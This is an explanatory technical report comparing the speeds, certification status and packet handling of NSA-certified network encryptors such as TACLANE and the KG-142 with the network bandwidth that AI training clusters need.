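# Government high-assurance network encryptors and the bandwidth of AI training clusters

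## What is a high-assurance encryptor, and what does a training cluster's network do?

A high-assurance network encryptor is a hardware device that encrypts all the data leaving a protected network for an unprotected one. A second device at the far end decrypts it. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies these devices for classified government traffic, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies use them to send secrets over lines they do not control. An AI training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) that a network joins into what is effectively one computer. Anyone who wants to guard the training of a frontier model as a government guards its secrets will ask whether these encryptors can protect the cluster's network. Certified devices run at 100 megabits to hundreds of gigabits per second, while a training network carries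 hundreds of gigabits per second or more for each accelerator.

### The red side and the black side

Engineers call this kind of device *inline* because it sits in the path of the traffic, with one port facing the trusted network and another facing the untrusted one. The trusted side is called red and the untrusted side black. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the *RED/BLACK concept* as the separation of circuits and equipment that handle classified plain text (red) from those that handle unclassified information (black). Properly encrypted data can travel on the black side.

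When a server in Virginia sends a file to a server in Colorado, it puts unencrypted packets on its local red network. The encryptor at the edge of the site receives each packet at its red port, encrypts it, attaches an authentication tag (a checksum that nobody can forge without the key) and sends the result out of its black port. A telecom company's equipment carries it across the country. In Colorado, a second encryptor with matching keys recomputes the tag and discards the packet if anyone has altered it. Otherwise it decrypts the packet and passes the original to the red network there. Neither server needs special software, but every packet has to go through the encryptors, so an encryptor slower than the line limits traffic to its own speed.

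An eavesdropper on the black side can still see when the two sites communicate and how much they send. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that writes security policy for US national security systems, calls drawing inferences from these patterns *traffic analysis*. One remedy is padding, in which the equipment generates mock data to disguise the real volume, but this uses bandwidth.

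The device does not protect traffic on the red side. Anyone who taps a wire there can read what crosses it, so a red network that carries classified information must be in a controlled space, an area whose physical security the government has approved for handling such information unencrypted.

### Type 1 certification

The 2010 CNSS glossary defined a *Type 1* product as cryptographic equipment that the NSA has classified or certified for encrypting classified and sensitive US national security information "when appropriately keyed". Type 1 products are developed under the NSA's own processes and use algorithms it has approved. Commercial equipment ranks lower on the same scale. A Type 3 product follows commercial standards and protects unclassified sensitive information, while a Type 4 product has no government certification.

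Makers and buyers still use the term "Type 1", though it is somewhat dated. CNSS marked it as a candidate for deletion in 2010, and NIST reproduces nearly the same definition from the 2015 edition under the name "NSA-approved product".

The NSA certifies each encryptor model up to a specific classification level. In 2023 it certified the TACLANE-ES10, made by the defence contractor General Dynamics, for information up to Top Secret (General Dynamics Mission Systems, *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A*, 2023). Most TACLANE models may also carry sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that requires approval beyond an ordinary clearance. The smaller TACLANE-C175N is certified only up to Secret (General Dynamics Mission Systems, *Compare TACLANE Encryptors*).

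A development contract comes well before a certification, and company announcements can blur the two. General Dynamics Mission Systems (2022) reported an NSA contract to design, build and test a "certifiable" 400-gigabit encryptor, meaning that certification was a goal.

### What the owner has to do

Most Type 1 encryptors are *controlled cryptographic items* (CCI). NIST's *controlled cryptographic item (CCI)* defines these as secure equipment that is itself unclassified but must be tracked by its holders through the government's control system for communications security (COMSEC) material. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs US arms transfers to other governments, treats an entire inline encryptor as CCI, whereas a secure radio may be CCI only because it contains a certified module.

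An encryptor that holds an operational key can decrypt secret traffic, so it needs far more protection than an empty one. Many models therefore have a removable token called a cryptographic ignition key. Removing it leaves the device unusable and unclassified, according to NATO's *TACLANE FLEX (KG-175F)*, a page in the alliance's catalogue of security products. ATO Pathways' *COMSEC Account Management*, a third-party copy of a US Defense Department inspection item, gives an example of the rules for tactical settings. Staff who run a device outside a safe, vault or secure room must keep it in a controlled area, in a locked closet or rack that only administrators and COMSEC personnel can open. They must also remove the ignition key and store it elsewhere unless somebody watches the device continuously.

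A private company must meet further requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022), a contractor needs a COMSEC account to receive accountable COMSEC material, and a government office opens the account in connection with a contract. The company's security officer, the account manager and the manager's alternate must first hold final security clearances, and the manager and alternate must be US citizens. A government representative or designee briefs all three. The company may destroy the material only at the government's direction. The strictest provisions, which include a possible polygraph examination, apply to classified cryptographic information, which does not include CCI. Even so, the account requirement is an obstacle for an AI developer with no government contract, regardless of how fast the encryptors are.

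CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) created a class of NSA-approved equipment with lighter handling rules. When the equipment contains no key, holders may treat it much like computers or military radios. The class covers information only up to Secret, and Top Secret information normally requires classified or CCI equipment. The TACLANE-C175N is the only model in General Dynamics' table with the lighter handling. It is among the slowest, at 100 megabits per second, and every faster model is CCI.

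### HAIPE and EDE-CIS

Data usually crosses a network in Internet Protocol (IP) packets carried inside Ethernet frames. Switches move the frames across a local network or a single link, and routers use the addresses in the packets to forward them from network to network. Ethernet is layer 2 and IP is layer 3, and the NSA has a separate specification for encryptors at each layer.

A High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor, or HAIPE, encrypts each IP packet and encloses it in a new one that any router can forward. Two devices can therefore protect the traffic between them across any IP network, including the public internet. CNSS's *National Policy Governing the Use of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE) Products* (2007) required agencies, starting in October 2008, to buy IP encryptors that comply with the HAIPE specification. The design uses public internet standards, chiefly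 the Encapsulating Security Payload, the packet format that commercial virtual private networks also use. The NSA certifies each device for security and for interoperability with other makers' devices. The specification contained no performance requirements, and CNSS advised buyers to settle performance with the vendor, so a HAIPE certificate is not evidence of a device's speed.

Devices built to the Ethernet Data Encryption Cryptographic Interoperability Specification, or EDE-CIS, encrypt Ethernet frames and build on MACsec, the public standard for encrypting Ethernet. IEEE, the engineering body that maintains MACsec, extended it to Ethernet data encryption devices in *802.1AEcg-2017* (2017). The standard treats these devices as two-port bridges that protect a connection without the equipment on either side having to take part. Devices that share keys for such a connection form a *connectivity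 association*.

General Dynamics Mission Systems, which sells both layer 2 and layer 3 encryptors, compares them in *Test Your Knowledge*. It says layer 3 suits many scattered or mobile users, while layer 2 suits a few fixed sites with large volumes of data, because the extra headers of IP encryption add overhead that becomes noticeable as throughput rises. It also describes layer 2 protection as link by link, with decryption and re-encryption at every hop, which is true of the simplest arrangement but not of all. *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption*, from the international security evaluation scheme Common Criteria, distinguishes hop-by-hop use across one untrusted link from use over a carrier Ethernet service, in which a telecom company sells what looks to the customer like a single long cable. There, the encrypted frames can cross the company's switches without any of those switches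 holding a key.

Data passing between accelerators in a data centre may cross several switches. With hop-by-hop encryption, each switch handles the data unencrypted, so the switches count as red equipment and the owner has to guard them accordingly.

### Why training needs a network

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training repeats the same kind of step many times. In each step, an accelerator runs some examples through the model, measures the error and computes a *gradient*, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the error.

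No single chip can hold a frontier model or get through the training data in reasonable time, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. Different copies of the model process different examples and must combine their gradients before the parameters can be updated. Within a copy, different accelerators hold different layers, or slices of the same layer. They pass on activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, and receive gradients in return. Some schemes also spread the parameters across the memory of many accelerators and collect them when they are needed to compute a layer. All of this traffic recurs at every training step.

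Most of it takes the form of *collective operations*, exchanges in which many accelerators combine or share data at once. The best known is all-reduce, which starts with a different gradient on each accelerator and ends with the sum of all of them on every one. Suppose that *N* accelerators each hold a gradient of *S* bytes. In the ring method they form a circle and cut the gradient into *N* pieces. For *N* − 1 rounds each accelerator sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values to it; for another *N* − 1 rounds the finished sums travel round the circle. Each accelerator therefore sends

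2 × (*N* − 1) × *S* / *N* bytes.

With a gradient of 1 gigabyte, each accelerator sends 1.5 gigabytes in a cluster of four and just under 2 in a cluster of a thousand. The volume per accelerator hardly grows with the size of the cluster, but the number of rounds does, reaching 1,998 for a thousand accelerators. Since each round depends on the one before it, an extra microsecond on every transfer would lengthen the operation by about two milliseconds. Communication software uses tree-shaped and layered variants partly to cut the number of rounds.

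An accelerator that needs the result of a collective operation must wait for the slowest participant to finish. If one link in the ring falls to half speed, all the other links are idle much of the time. An undersized encryptor on a single connection would have the same effect.

### Three networks

The *scale-up* network connects the accelerators within a rack or pod, from a handful to dozens or more, over very short, very fast links. Nvidia's version is NVLink. Developers use the scale-up network for the most demanding data exchanges, such as those between slices of one model layer.

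Racks connect to one another through the *scale-out* network, also called the back-end network. A separate front-end network leads to storage and users. The scale-out network runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a rival technology from high-performance computing. Either way, it relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which keeps delay very low by moving data between the memories of two machines without passing through their operating systems. NVLink and InfiniBand use their own link formats, so an EDE-CIS device, which is built for Ethernet frames, cannot encrypt their traffic as it stands.

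The third network connects a developer's sites. Developers use it to spread a training run over several buildings or cities, or to move data and finished models between them. Its links can cross ground that the developer does not control, which is the situation inline encryptors are designed for.

### Bits, bytes and directions

Makers of network equipment give speeds in bits per second, while makers of accelerators often use bytes, which are eight bits each. A network port of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) moves 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Copying a terabyte over a 100 Gb/s line takes at least 80 seconds.

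The second trap is that a quoted speed may count traffic in one direction or both. A *full-duplex* connection carries traffic both ways at the same time, and the *aggregate* rate is the sum of the two. NATO's *KG-142*, a catalogue page for a Type 1 EDE-CIS encryptor from the US company Viasat, lists the speed as 100 Gb/s and also as 200 Gb/s aggregate, because the device can encrypt 100 Gb/s outbound while it decrypts 100 Gb/s inbound. General Dynamics reached the 1.6 terabits per second in its 2022 announcement by counting two 400 Gb/s modules in both directions. Defense Advancement's *KG-255X Inline Network Encryptor*, a trade listing, gives "2 Gbps (1 Gbps aggregate)", which must be the wrong way round, since the aggregate cannot be smaller than the rate in one direction.

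Accelerator makers also tend to quote the two-way total. Nvidia advertises 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each Blackwell-generation GPU, which is 0.9 terabytes, or 7.2 terabits, per second each way. That is 72 times the KG-142's 100 Gb/s each way. Comparing the 7.2 terabits with the encryptor's aggregate figure would give a ratio of 36, and confusing bits with bytes would introduce a further eightfold error. Device speeds below are rates in each direction unless labelled "aggregate".

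## How fast are the certified encryptors?

The fastest IP encryptor with a publicly announced NSA certification is General Dynamics' TACLANE-10G, certified in 2015, which runs at 10 Gb/s in each direction. The fastest such Ethernet encryptor is Viasat's KG-142, certified in 2017, which runs at 100 Gb/s. Neither company appears to have announced a certification for anything faster since then. General Dynamics also advertises an Ethernet encryptor that runs at 400 Gb/s or more, but its certification status is complicated.

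### The devices

For Viasat's models, the speeds in the table are half the advertised aggregate. The sizes and power figures for the TACLANE models come from General Dynamics Mission Systems' comparison table. Those for the Viasat models come from Viasat's datasheets *KG-250X family* (2025) and *KG-255X* (2025) and its 2017 datasheet for the KG-142. Dimensions are height × width × depth in inches. One rack unit (1U) is 1.75 inches of height in a standard 19-inch equipment rack.

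| Device | Layer | Rate each way | Size | Power | NSA certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-Nano (KG-175N) | 3 | 100 Mb/s | 1.2 × 3.5 × 2.25 | 5 W | October 2019 |
| KG-250X | 3 | 100 Mb/s | 1.5 × 4.5 × 8.5 | 14 W | May 2011 |
| TACLANE-FLEX (KG-175F) | 3 | 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s | 1.6 × 5.5 × 10.9 | 32 W | July 2017 |
| TACLANE-1G (KG-175G) | 3 | 1 Gb/s | 1.7 × 8.6 × 12.5 | 40 W | Yes; model dates from 2012 |
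| KG-255X | 3 or 2 | 1 Gb/s | 1.5 × 7.9 × 13.6 | 39 W | Yes; datasheet gives no date |
| TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) | 3 | 10 Gb/s | 3.5 × 19 × 23 (2U) | 210 W | April 2015 |
| TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) | 2 | 10 Gb/s | 1.6 × 8.5 × 11.5 (half of 1U) | 22 W | October 2023 |
| KG-142 | 2 | 100 Gb/s | 1.7 × 17.1 × 22.5 (1U) | 141 W | March 2017 |
| TACLANE-ASP with one or two ES100 modules | 2 | 100 or 200 Gb/s | 1.7 × 19 × 24 (1U) | 95 or 165 W | None announced |
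| TACLANE-ASP with one or two ES400 modules | 2 | 400 or 800 Gb/s | 1.7 × 19 × 24 (1U) | 360 or 640 W | None announced |
| KG-530 | SONET | 40 Gb/s | – | – | May 2011; production ended 2015 |
| KG-540B | InfiniBand storage | 16 Gb/s | 4U | 325 W | Yes; datasheet gives no date |

The encryptors differ widely in how much power they use for each gigabit per second. The TACLANE-10G needs 21 watts, the pocket-sized Nano 50, and the KG-142 1.4. General Dynamics' figures for a chassis with two ES400 modules work out to 0.8. The TACLANE-10G and the ES10 come from the same company and run at the same speed, but the TACLANE-10G fills two rack units and draws 210 watts, while the ES10 takes up half a unit and draws 22. The ES10 is eight years newer, and it also has a simpler job because it works on Ethernet frames instead of IP packets.

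The dates show when each model was first certified. Makers keep updating the software, so an old date does not mean obsolete cryptography. The KG-250X received its certificate for version 3 of the HAIPE specification (ViaSat, 2011), and its 2025 datasheet lists version 4.2.5.

### IP encryptors up to 10 Gb/s

Most HAIPE models are for soldiers and vehicles, where weight matters more than speed. The Nano weighs less than eight ounces. General Dynamics (2019) announced the Nano's certification for information up to Top Secret/SCI and promoted it for units in the field. ViaSat described the KG-250X as small enough for a cargo pocket. A later variant, the KG-250X-G, has a faster port and 400 Mb/s of encryption capacity, which it can split evenly between the two directions or give almost entirely to one. Its full-duplex rate is therefore 200 Mb/s in each direction.

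Three models reach 1 Gb/s. General Dynamics (2017) announced the certification of the TACLANE-FLEX, describing it as the first HAIPE whose speed a customer could choose, from 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. The older TACLANE-1G is somewhat larger and runs only at 1 Gb/s. According to Shephard Media's *TACLANE-1G encryptor certified to Top Secret and below*, General Dynamics announced its certification on 30 January; the company's product timeline places the model in 2012. Viasat's equivalent, the KG-255X, is unusual because its owner can switch it between HAIPE and EDE-CIS. In Ethernet mode it can connect directly to a KG-142, so a small office could use it to reach a data centre that has the faster device, but the link would still be limited to 1 Gb/s each way.

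Only the TACLANE-10G is faster than these. General Dynamics (2015) said that the NSA's certificate authorised US government organisations to order it, so certification is a condition of sale as well as a mark of quality. In January 2026, General Dynamics still marketed it as the fastest HAIPE (*TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*). Viasat's fastest HAIPE, the KG-255X, is not close to it. So the top speed for IP encryptors has not changed in about eleven years. Other firms or the government may have faster equipment that they do not advertise, but a private buyer could hardly plan around it.

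### Ethernet encryptors up to 100 Gb/s

ViaSat introduced the KG-142 in August 2016 and claimed it was ten times faster than the systems then in use (C4ISRNET, 2016). The NSA had certified it by March 2017, according to the company announcement *ViaSat Delivers 1st NSA-Certified Type 1 100 Gbps Ethernet Encryptor* (ASDNews, 2017). It was then the only certified Type 1 Ethernet encryptor at 100 Gb/s.

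The first version followed the Ethernet Security Specification, an earlier NSA standard. One device could not yet serve several distant sites or run on 10 Gb/s ports, because ViaSat was still developing the software for both. The datasheet from later that year includes both features and offers a choice of one, two or four 10 Gb/s channels or a single 100 Gb/s channel. The device therefore reaches its full rate only on a 100 Gb/s port, and its maximum on 10 Gb/s ports is 40 Gb/s. A later software upgrade made it compliant with EDE-CIS. *Viasat Announces NSA Standard Certification of KG-142 Encryptor*, an undated notice from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, reports that second certification.

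The NSA has certified the KG-142 for Top Secret/SCI information, but NATO lists it for NATO information only up to NATO SECRET.

The newer TACLANE-ES10 is much slower, at 10 Gb/s, but it can be used in places where the KG-142 cannot. It weighs 6.2 pounds to the KG-142's 28, and General Dynamics built it to military standards for shock, dust and rain. In *TACLANE-ES10 (KG-185A) Encryptor*, the company suggests using it for links between data centres, for disaster recovery and to replace older link encryptors. Two fit side by side in one rack unit, providing 20 Gb/s in the space where a KG-142 provides 100 Gb/s.

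### Faster devices without an announced certification

General Dynamics' competitor to the KG-142 is the TACLANE Adaptable Security Platform (ASP), a chassis that holds one or two removable encryption modules. The ES100 module runs at up to 100 Gb/s in each direction and the ES400 at up to 400 Gb/s. Two ES400s would give 800 Gb/s in one rack unit, eight times the rate of a KG-142.

When General Dynamics won the NSA's 400 Gb/s contract in May 2022, it promised more than eight times the speed of any encryptor then certified. The new chassis's aggregate 1.6 Tb/s is exactly eight times the KG-142's 200 Gb/s, but the chassis contains two modules, so each module is four times as fast as a KG-142. The eightfold ratio also confirms that General Dynamics considered the KG-142 the fastest certified encryptor.

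The ES100 and ES400 have taken longer than General Dynamics expected. When the company announced the ES10's certification in October 2023, it said that they would "soon follow". Three months later, General Dynamics' *High Assurance Encryptor Manufacturer Announces Unique KMI-Enabled Product Offering* (2024) described the ES10 as certified and the ASP and ES100 as still in development, and did not mention the ES400. By November 2024 a promotional card, General Dynamics' *TACLANE Portfolio Grows as the Threat Evolves* (2024), advertised the platform with both modules as the fastest Ethernet encryptor ever, but this was an advertising claim, not a certificate. A year later, the heading of General Dynamics' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions (100Gb-1.6Tb)* still read "coming soon".

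General Dynamics had removed the "coming soon" label by February 2026. Its *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* invited customers to ask for prices and opened registration for a training course on the ES10 and ES100, but not the ES400. It also described the platform as eight times faster than any available Ethernet encryptor. In April 2026, the company's *TACLANE E-Series Enterprise Security Solutions* listed the rates of both modules but no certification for either.

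The comparison table could easily mislead a buyer. It lists the ES100 and ES400 beside the certified models, under an introduction that describes the whole TACLANE range as certified, and marks both for Top Secret/SCI. For a module in development, that is the level the designers are aiming for. General Dynamics has publicised the certifications of the TACLANE-1G, 10G, FLEX, Nano and ES10 but has announced none for the ES100 or ES400, which is fairly good evidence that the NSA had not certified these two modules when those pages appeared. It is not conclusive, because a company can receive a certificate some time before announcing it.

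As of July 2026, Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* page still described the KG-142 as the only certified Ethernet encryptor of its kind in the field at 200 Gb/s aggregate. This deserves less weight than General Dynamics' own pages, because Viasat is a competitor and has every reason to keep the claim on its website for as long as possible.

The ES10 and the KG-142 are certified. The maker of the ES100 quotes prices for it and trains operators, but a buyer who needs it for classified traffic would have to see the certificate. The 400 and 800 Gb/s figures are design speeds that the maker claims. The ES100's published nominal power draw has also changed, from 125 watts with one module and 200 watts with two on the November 2025 page to 95 and 165 watts in the comparison table a month later.

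Nearly four years passed between the 2022 contract and the April 2026 page, which is long by the standard of General Dynamics' earlier work. Space Daily's *General Dynamics Developing High-Speed Data Encryptor* (2009) reported a $7.6 million contract for the 40 Gb/s KG-530 in November 2009, and the certificate came eighteen months later. The 400 Gb/s module may be harder to build, or the newer specification may have slowed the evaluation, but General Dynamics has given no reason.

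Viasat is working on a successor to the KG-142 under its own government award. Viasat (2025) expects the device to encrypt 3.2 terabits per second aggregate in one rack unit, or 1.6 terabits each way, which is sixteen times the KG-142's rate and twice that of a full ASP. The company calls it "high-assurance (formerly Type 1)" and still has to develop it and get it certified. It estimates a 60% power saving over its current products but does not say whether that is per device or per gigabit. If the saving is per device, the successor would draw about 56 watts, less than a tenth of a full ASP's draw at twice the speed. If it is per gigabit, the successor would draw about 900 watts, which seems far more plausible.

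### Two devices for other kinds of network

At least one Type 1 encryptor passed 10 Gb/s before the 100 Gb/s KG-142. In May 2011, General Dynamics (2011) announced that the KG-530 had been certified for information up to Top Secret/SCI. It encrypted a full 40 Gb/s line on SONET, the optical transmission standard that telephone companies used for their long-distance networks before Ethernet displaced it. The company intended it for very large image, data and video files. According to General Dynamics' *KG-530 High Speed SONET Encryptor*, production ended in December 2015, and the company recommended the TACLANE-10G instead, which has a quarter of the speed. The end of production explains how ViaSat could claim a tenfold advance over current systems in 2016, five years after a 40 Gb/s encryptor was certified.

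The KG-540B works on InfiniBand, which many AI training clusters use, but it is a data-at-rest encryptor. It encrypts files on their way into a storage system and decrypts them on the way out, and does not protect messages between processors. General Dynamics' product page, *ProtecD@R High Speed Encryptor (KG-540B)*, suggests it for supercomputing centres and gives its speed as 32 Gb/s. The datasheet of the same name lists that speed as aggregate, which would be 16 Gb/s each way if split evenly. The device takes up four rack units and weighs nearly 42 pounds.

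The NSA has been willing to certify equipment for InfiniBand, but the encryptor it certified sits at the edge of a storage system and has lower throughput than a single modern network port.

### Growth since 2000

General Dynamics' product timeline covers a quarter of a century of its TACLANE encryptors, starting with the original model in 2000, which it lists at 10 Mb/s each way. A 100 Mb/s model followed in 2001, the first IP encryptor that the NSA had certified at that speed, and a 1 Gb/s model arrived by 2006. The company then spent several years on smaller devices, including the 100 Mb/s TACLANE-Micro of 2007, which became the most widely deployed model. The TACLANE-10G appears under 2014 and received its certificate in April 2015. Each increase in speed was tenfold, matching the standard Ethernet port speeds.

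The average growth rate over a period is

(final speed ÷ initial speed)^(1 ÷ years) − 1.

IP encryptors went from 10 Mb/s in 2000 to 10 Gb/s in 2015, a 1,000-fold increase. That is growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every eighteen months. Speeds have not increased since, so average growth from 2000 to 2026 is 30% a year.

With the KG-142 added, the series rises from 10 Mb/s in 2000 to 100 Gb/s in 2017, a factor of 10,000 in seventeen years. That is growth of 72% a year, or a doubling every fifteen months. At that rate, certified devices would have reached about 13 Tb/s by March 2026, but the certified maximum stayed at 100 Gb/s.

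The 72% figure overstates the pace of improvement because it starts with a slow IP device and ends with a fast Ethernet one. In 2011, the KG-530 ran at 40 Gb/s, while the fastest TACLANE ran at 1 Gb/s. From the KG-530 to the KG-142, the speed of the fastest certified network encryptor of any kind grew by a factor of 2.5 in just under six years, or 17% a year. That is a more realistic estimate of the pace at the top of the range, although it depends on only two devices.

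Certifying the ES400 would end the long pause but not restore the old trend. If the NSA certified it in late 2026, a single module would have four times the rate of the KG-142 after nine and a half years, or growth of about 16% a year. Counting both modules in the chassis raises this to 24%. Viasat's 1.6 Tb/s successor would improve the figures again, but the company has not announced a date.

Viasat's *Major Milestone* (2025) celebrates the delivery of the company's 100,000th high-assurance device, after more than 25 years in the business. That count covers all types of device, including tactical IP encryptors and equipment for satellites, and Viasat does not say how many were KG-142s.

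## What happens to a packet inside an encryptor, and what limits its speed?

The certified devices reach at most 10 Gb/s for IP and 100 Gb/s for Ethernet. A chip can run the cipher far faster than either speed. Looking up keys, numbering packets and checking for replays are harder to speed up, but they account for only part of the limit.

Nobody outside the programme can trace a packet completely through a HAIPE or EDE-CIS device, because the NSA has not published those specifications in full. The public standards beneath them determine most of the path, though a Type 1 device may add steps that no public document describes. The NSA has also released some of its own requirements, including *IPMEIR IS 1.0.1*, an interoperability specification for IP encryptors that covers the ESP packet format in the mode that network gateways use. General Dynamics' *TACLANE-10G Encryptor (KG-175X)* (2023)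 lists compliance with version 1.0 of it. Two NSA employees, Corcoran and Jenkins (2022), published rules for using the agency's approved public algorithms in IPsec, the family of internet standards to which ESP belongs.

### From the red port to the black port

Suppose a server in Virginia sends a 1,500-byte IP packet to a server in Colorado. The Virginia encryptor receives the packet on its red port and looks up the *security association* for it, a record of the key, the algorithm and a packet counter for traffic in one direction. The TACLANE-10G can hold 4,096 two-way pairs of these associations.

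The encryptor adds one to the counter and writes the new value into an ESP header, beside a number that identifies the association. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) defines the format. In *tunnel mode*, the device encrypts the entire original packet, including its addresses. It adds two bytes that record the amount of padding and the type of content, plus enough padding to make the total length a multiple of four bytes.

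Next, the device encrypts the data. *The Use of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) in IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Viega and McGrew, 2005) specifies how ESP uses AES-GCM. AES, the US government's public encryption standard, encrypts 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. In GCM, the device uses AES to encrypt a series of consecutive numbers, then combines the output with the data bit by bit. It also computes a 16-byte authentication tag over the encrypted data and the ESP header.

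The series must start from a value, called the *nonce*, that the device has never used with the same key. If two packets share a nonce, an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel the encryption and get the difference between the two original messages. In ESP the nonce consists of a four-byte value fixed for the life of the association and an eight-byte value sent with each packet.

Finally, the encryptor adds a new IP header to the front, with only the addresses of the two encryptors, and transmits the packet from the black port. The new packet contains a 20-byte IP header, 8 bytes of ESP header, 8 bytes of nonce, 1,504 encrypted bytes and the 16-byte tag, for a total of 1,556 bytes.

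The Colorado encryptor uses the number in the ESP header to find the key. It then compares the packet's counter with a sliding window of recently received values and discards duplicates and packets that are too old. This stops an attacker from resending recorded traffic. Kent puts this check before decryption partly because the cryptographic module may be slower than the line. The device next recomputes the tag, and if it does not match, discards the packet and logs the event. It moves the window forward only after a match, because otherwise a forged packet with a very high counter value could make it reject all the genuine packets that followed. The device then strips off the added bytes and sends the original packet out of the red port.

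ESP's default anti-replay window is 64 packets. The ESP standard recommends a larger one for fast links but gives no size for multi-gigabit devices. At 400 Gb/s, 64 packets of 4,096 bytes pass in about 5 microseconds, so the receiver would drop a genuine packet that a slower route delayed by more than that.

### The path through an Ethernet encryptor

An Ethernet encryptor applies MACsec to each frame on its way to the black port. MACsec leaves the destination and source addresses readable so that switches on the black side can forward the frame. The device inserts a marker called the SecTAG after the addresses, encrypts everything that follows and appends a 16-byte authentication tag. Mick Seaman, the editor of the MACsec standard, explains in *Suggestion for amendment to IEEE Std 802.1AE* (2025) that this tag also covers the addresses and the SecTAG, so nobody can alter them unnoticed.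 The SecTAG takes up 8 bytes, including a 4-byte packet counter. It grows to 16 bytes when it also has to identify the sender, which is unnecessary on a link between two devices.

The receiving device uses the SecTAG to pick the key, makes a preliminary replay check, verifies the tag, decrypts the frame and updates its counter. It must be able to hold two receiving keys at once so that changing keys does not interrupt traffic. IEEE's *Media Access Control (MAC) Security Amendment 2* (Seaman, ed., 2011 draft) sets the default replay window to zero. With that setting, the device discards any frame that arrives after one with a higher number. An owner may need to widen the window, because a carrier's network can reorder frames when it gives some of them priority.

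An Ethernet encryptor also has less to look up. General Dynamics lists 32 simultaneous connectivity associations for each TACLANE-ES100 module and 4,096 pairs of security associations for the TACLANE-10G. An IP encryptor that handles multicast, in which one packet goes to many receivers, may have to search its table by identifier and both addresses, then by identifier and destination, then by identifier alone. The extra searching may partly explain why the TACLANE-10G draws so much more power than the ES10, but General Dynamics has not published a breakdown of the power use.

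### How much bandwidth the added bytes use

The share of the transmitted bytes that carry the original packet is

efficiency = payload ÷ (payload + added bytes).

Here the payload is the packet or frame that enters the red port. With an IPv4 outer header, an ESP tunnel adds 56 bytes at each of the payload sizes below. MACsec adds 24 bytes on a link between two devices, or 32 bytes when the SecTAG includes the sender's identifier.

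| Payload (bytes) | ESP tunnel (+56) | MACsec (+24) | MACsec with sender (+32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53.3% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| 1,500 | 96.4% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| 4,096 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 9,000 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

An IPv6 outer header would add another 20 bytes. Real HAIPE devices may add slightly more or less overhead. For example, CNSS's list of HAIPE terms includes a technique that compresses the original packet's header.

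For large packets the throughput loss is around 1%, which would hardly matter to a training cluster. The loss is much greater for small packets. Ethernet adds 38 bytes to each packet for addresses, checks and the gap between frames, so a 64-byte IP packet takes 102 bytes of line time on the red side and 158 on the black side. If both ports run at the same speed, only about 65% of a full-rate stream of such packets can get out. A device's rated throughput is therefore of little use without a packet size, and manufacturers' data sheets seldom give one.

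Encryption expands a 1,500-byte packet to 1,556 bytes, but many Ethernet links accept packets of at most 1,500 bytes. Kent warns that splitting the encrypted packet into fragments significantly reduces performance. To avoid fragmentation, either the servers must send packets of no more than 1,446 bytes or the black network must accept larger frames. The TACLANE-10G supports large frames and can discover the largest packet that a route allows.

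These figures exclude padding against traffic analysis. Kent considers a constant stream of equal-sized packets the most secure form of padding, but impractical for many sites because each association would need its own reserved bandwidth.

### The cipher can keep up

AES works on blocks of 128 bits. At 800 Gb/s it has to process

800 × 10⁹ ÷ 128 = 6.25 billion blocks a second.

A hardware pipeline works on many blocks at once, each at a different stage of encryption, and can finish one block every clock cycle. At 1 GHz, one pipeline therefore handles 128 Gb/s and seven handle 896 Gb/s. A full-duplex device needs another seven to decrypt. Fourteen AES pipelines take a modest amount of circuitry on a modern chip.

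Adding pipelines can speed up a single packet in GCM because no block has to wait for another. Older modes feed the output of each block into the next, so extra pipelines don't help. Viega and McGrew chose counter mode for this reason and paired it with an authentication method that also runs in parallel. In 2005 they expected GCM to serve 10 and 40 Gb/s equipment, and the NSA certified the TACLANE-10G ten years later.

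GCM needs one extra AES operation per packet to compute the tag, but this does not penalise small packets in practice. At 800 Gb/s, minimum-size Ethernet frames protected by MACsec would need at most 4.8 billion AES operations a second. Large frames need more, because AES does not run during the gaps between frames or the addresses, which take up a larger share of the line when frames are small.

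The arithmetic applies only to AES. General Dynamics says the TACLANE-10G also runs "Suite A" algorithms, which the NSA designs and keeps secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much hardware they need.

Makers already build devices in parallel sections. Defense Advancement's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor*, a trade listing, describes Viasat's device as having the power of ten separate 10 Gb/s encryptors, though that may refer to its capacity rather than its circuits. The arrangement matters to a buyer because encryptors with separate keys could not share one fast connection without first splitting it. Each ES100 module in the TACLANE-ASP has its own pair of red and black ports, so two modules protect two 100 Gb/s links, but a single 200 Gb/s link would have to be divided between them.

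### Packet rates and counters

While the cipher's work depends on the number of bytes, the lookups, counters and replay checks depend on the number of packets. A minimum-size Ethernet frame occupies 84 bytes of line time, including the gap. At 400 Gb/s,

400 × 10⁹ ÷ (84 × 8) = 595 million frames a second,

or one every 1.7 nanoseconds. A chip running at 1 GHz has fewer than two clock cycles for each. Extra hardware cannot simply divide this work up, as it can with AES, because frames under the same key must take their numbers from one sequence.

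The original MACsec and ESP counters have 32 bits, so they run out after about 4.3 billion packets. At 595 million frames a second, that takes 7.2 seconds. MACsec adds at least 24 bytes to each frame, so a fully loaded line carries fewer frames a second and the counter lasts 9.3 seconds, in line with the IEEE draft's figure of about 9 seconds. Seaman's *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering* had earlier given a little over 2 seconds, but that is roughly how long a quarter of the counter lasts.

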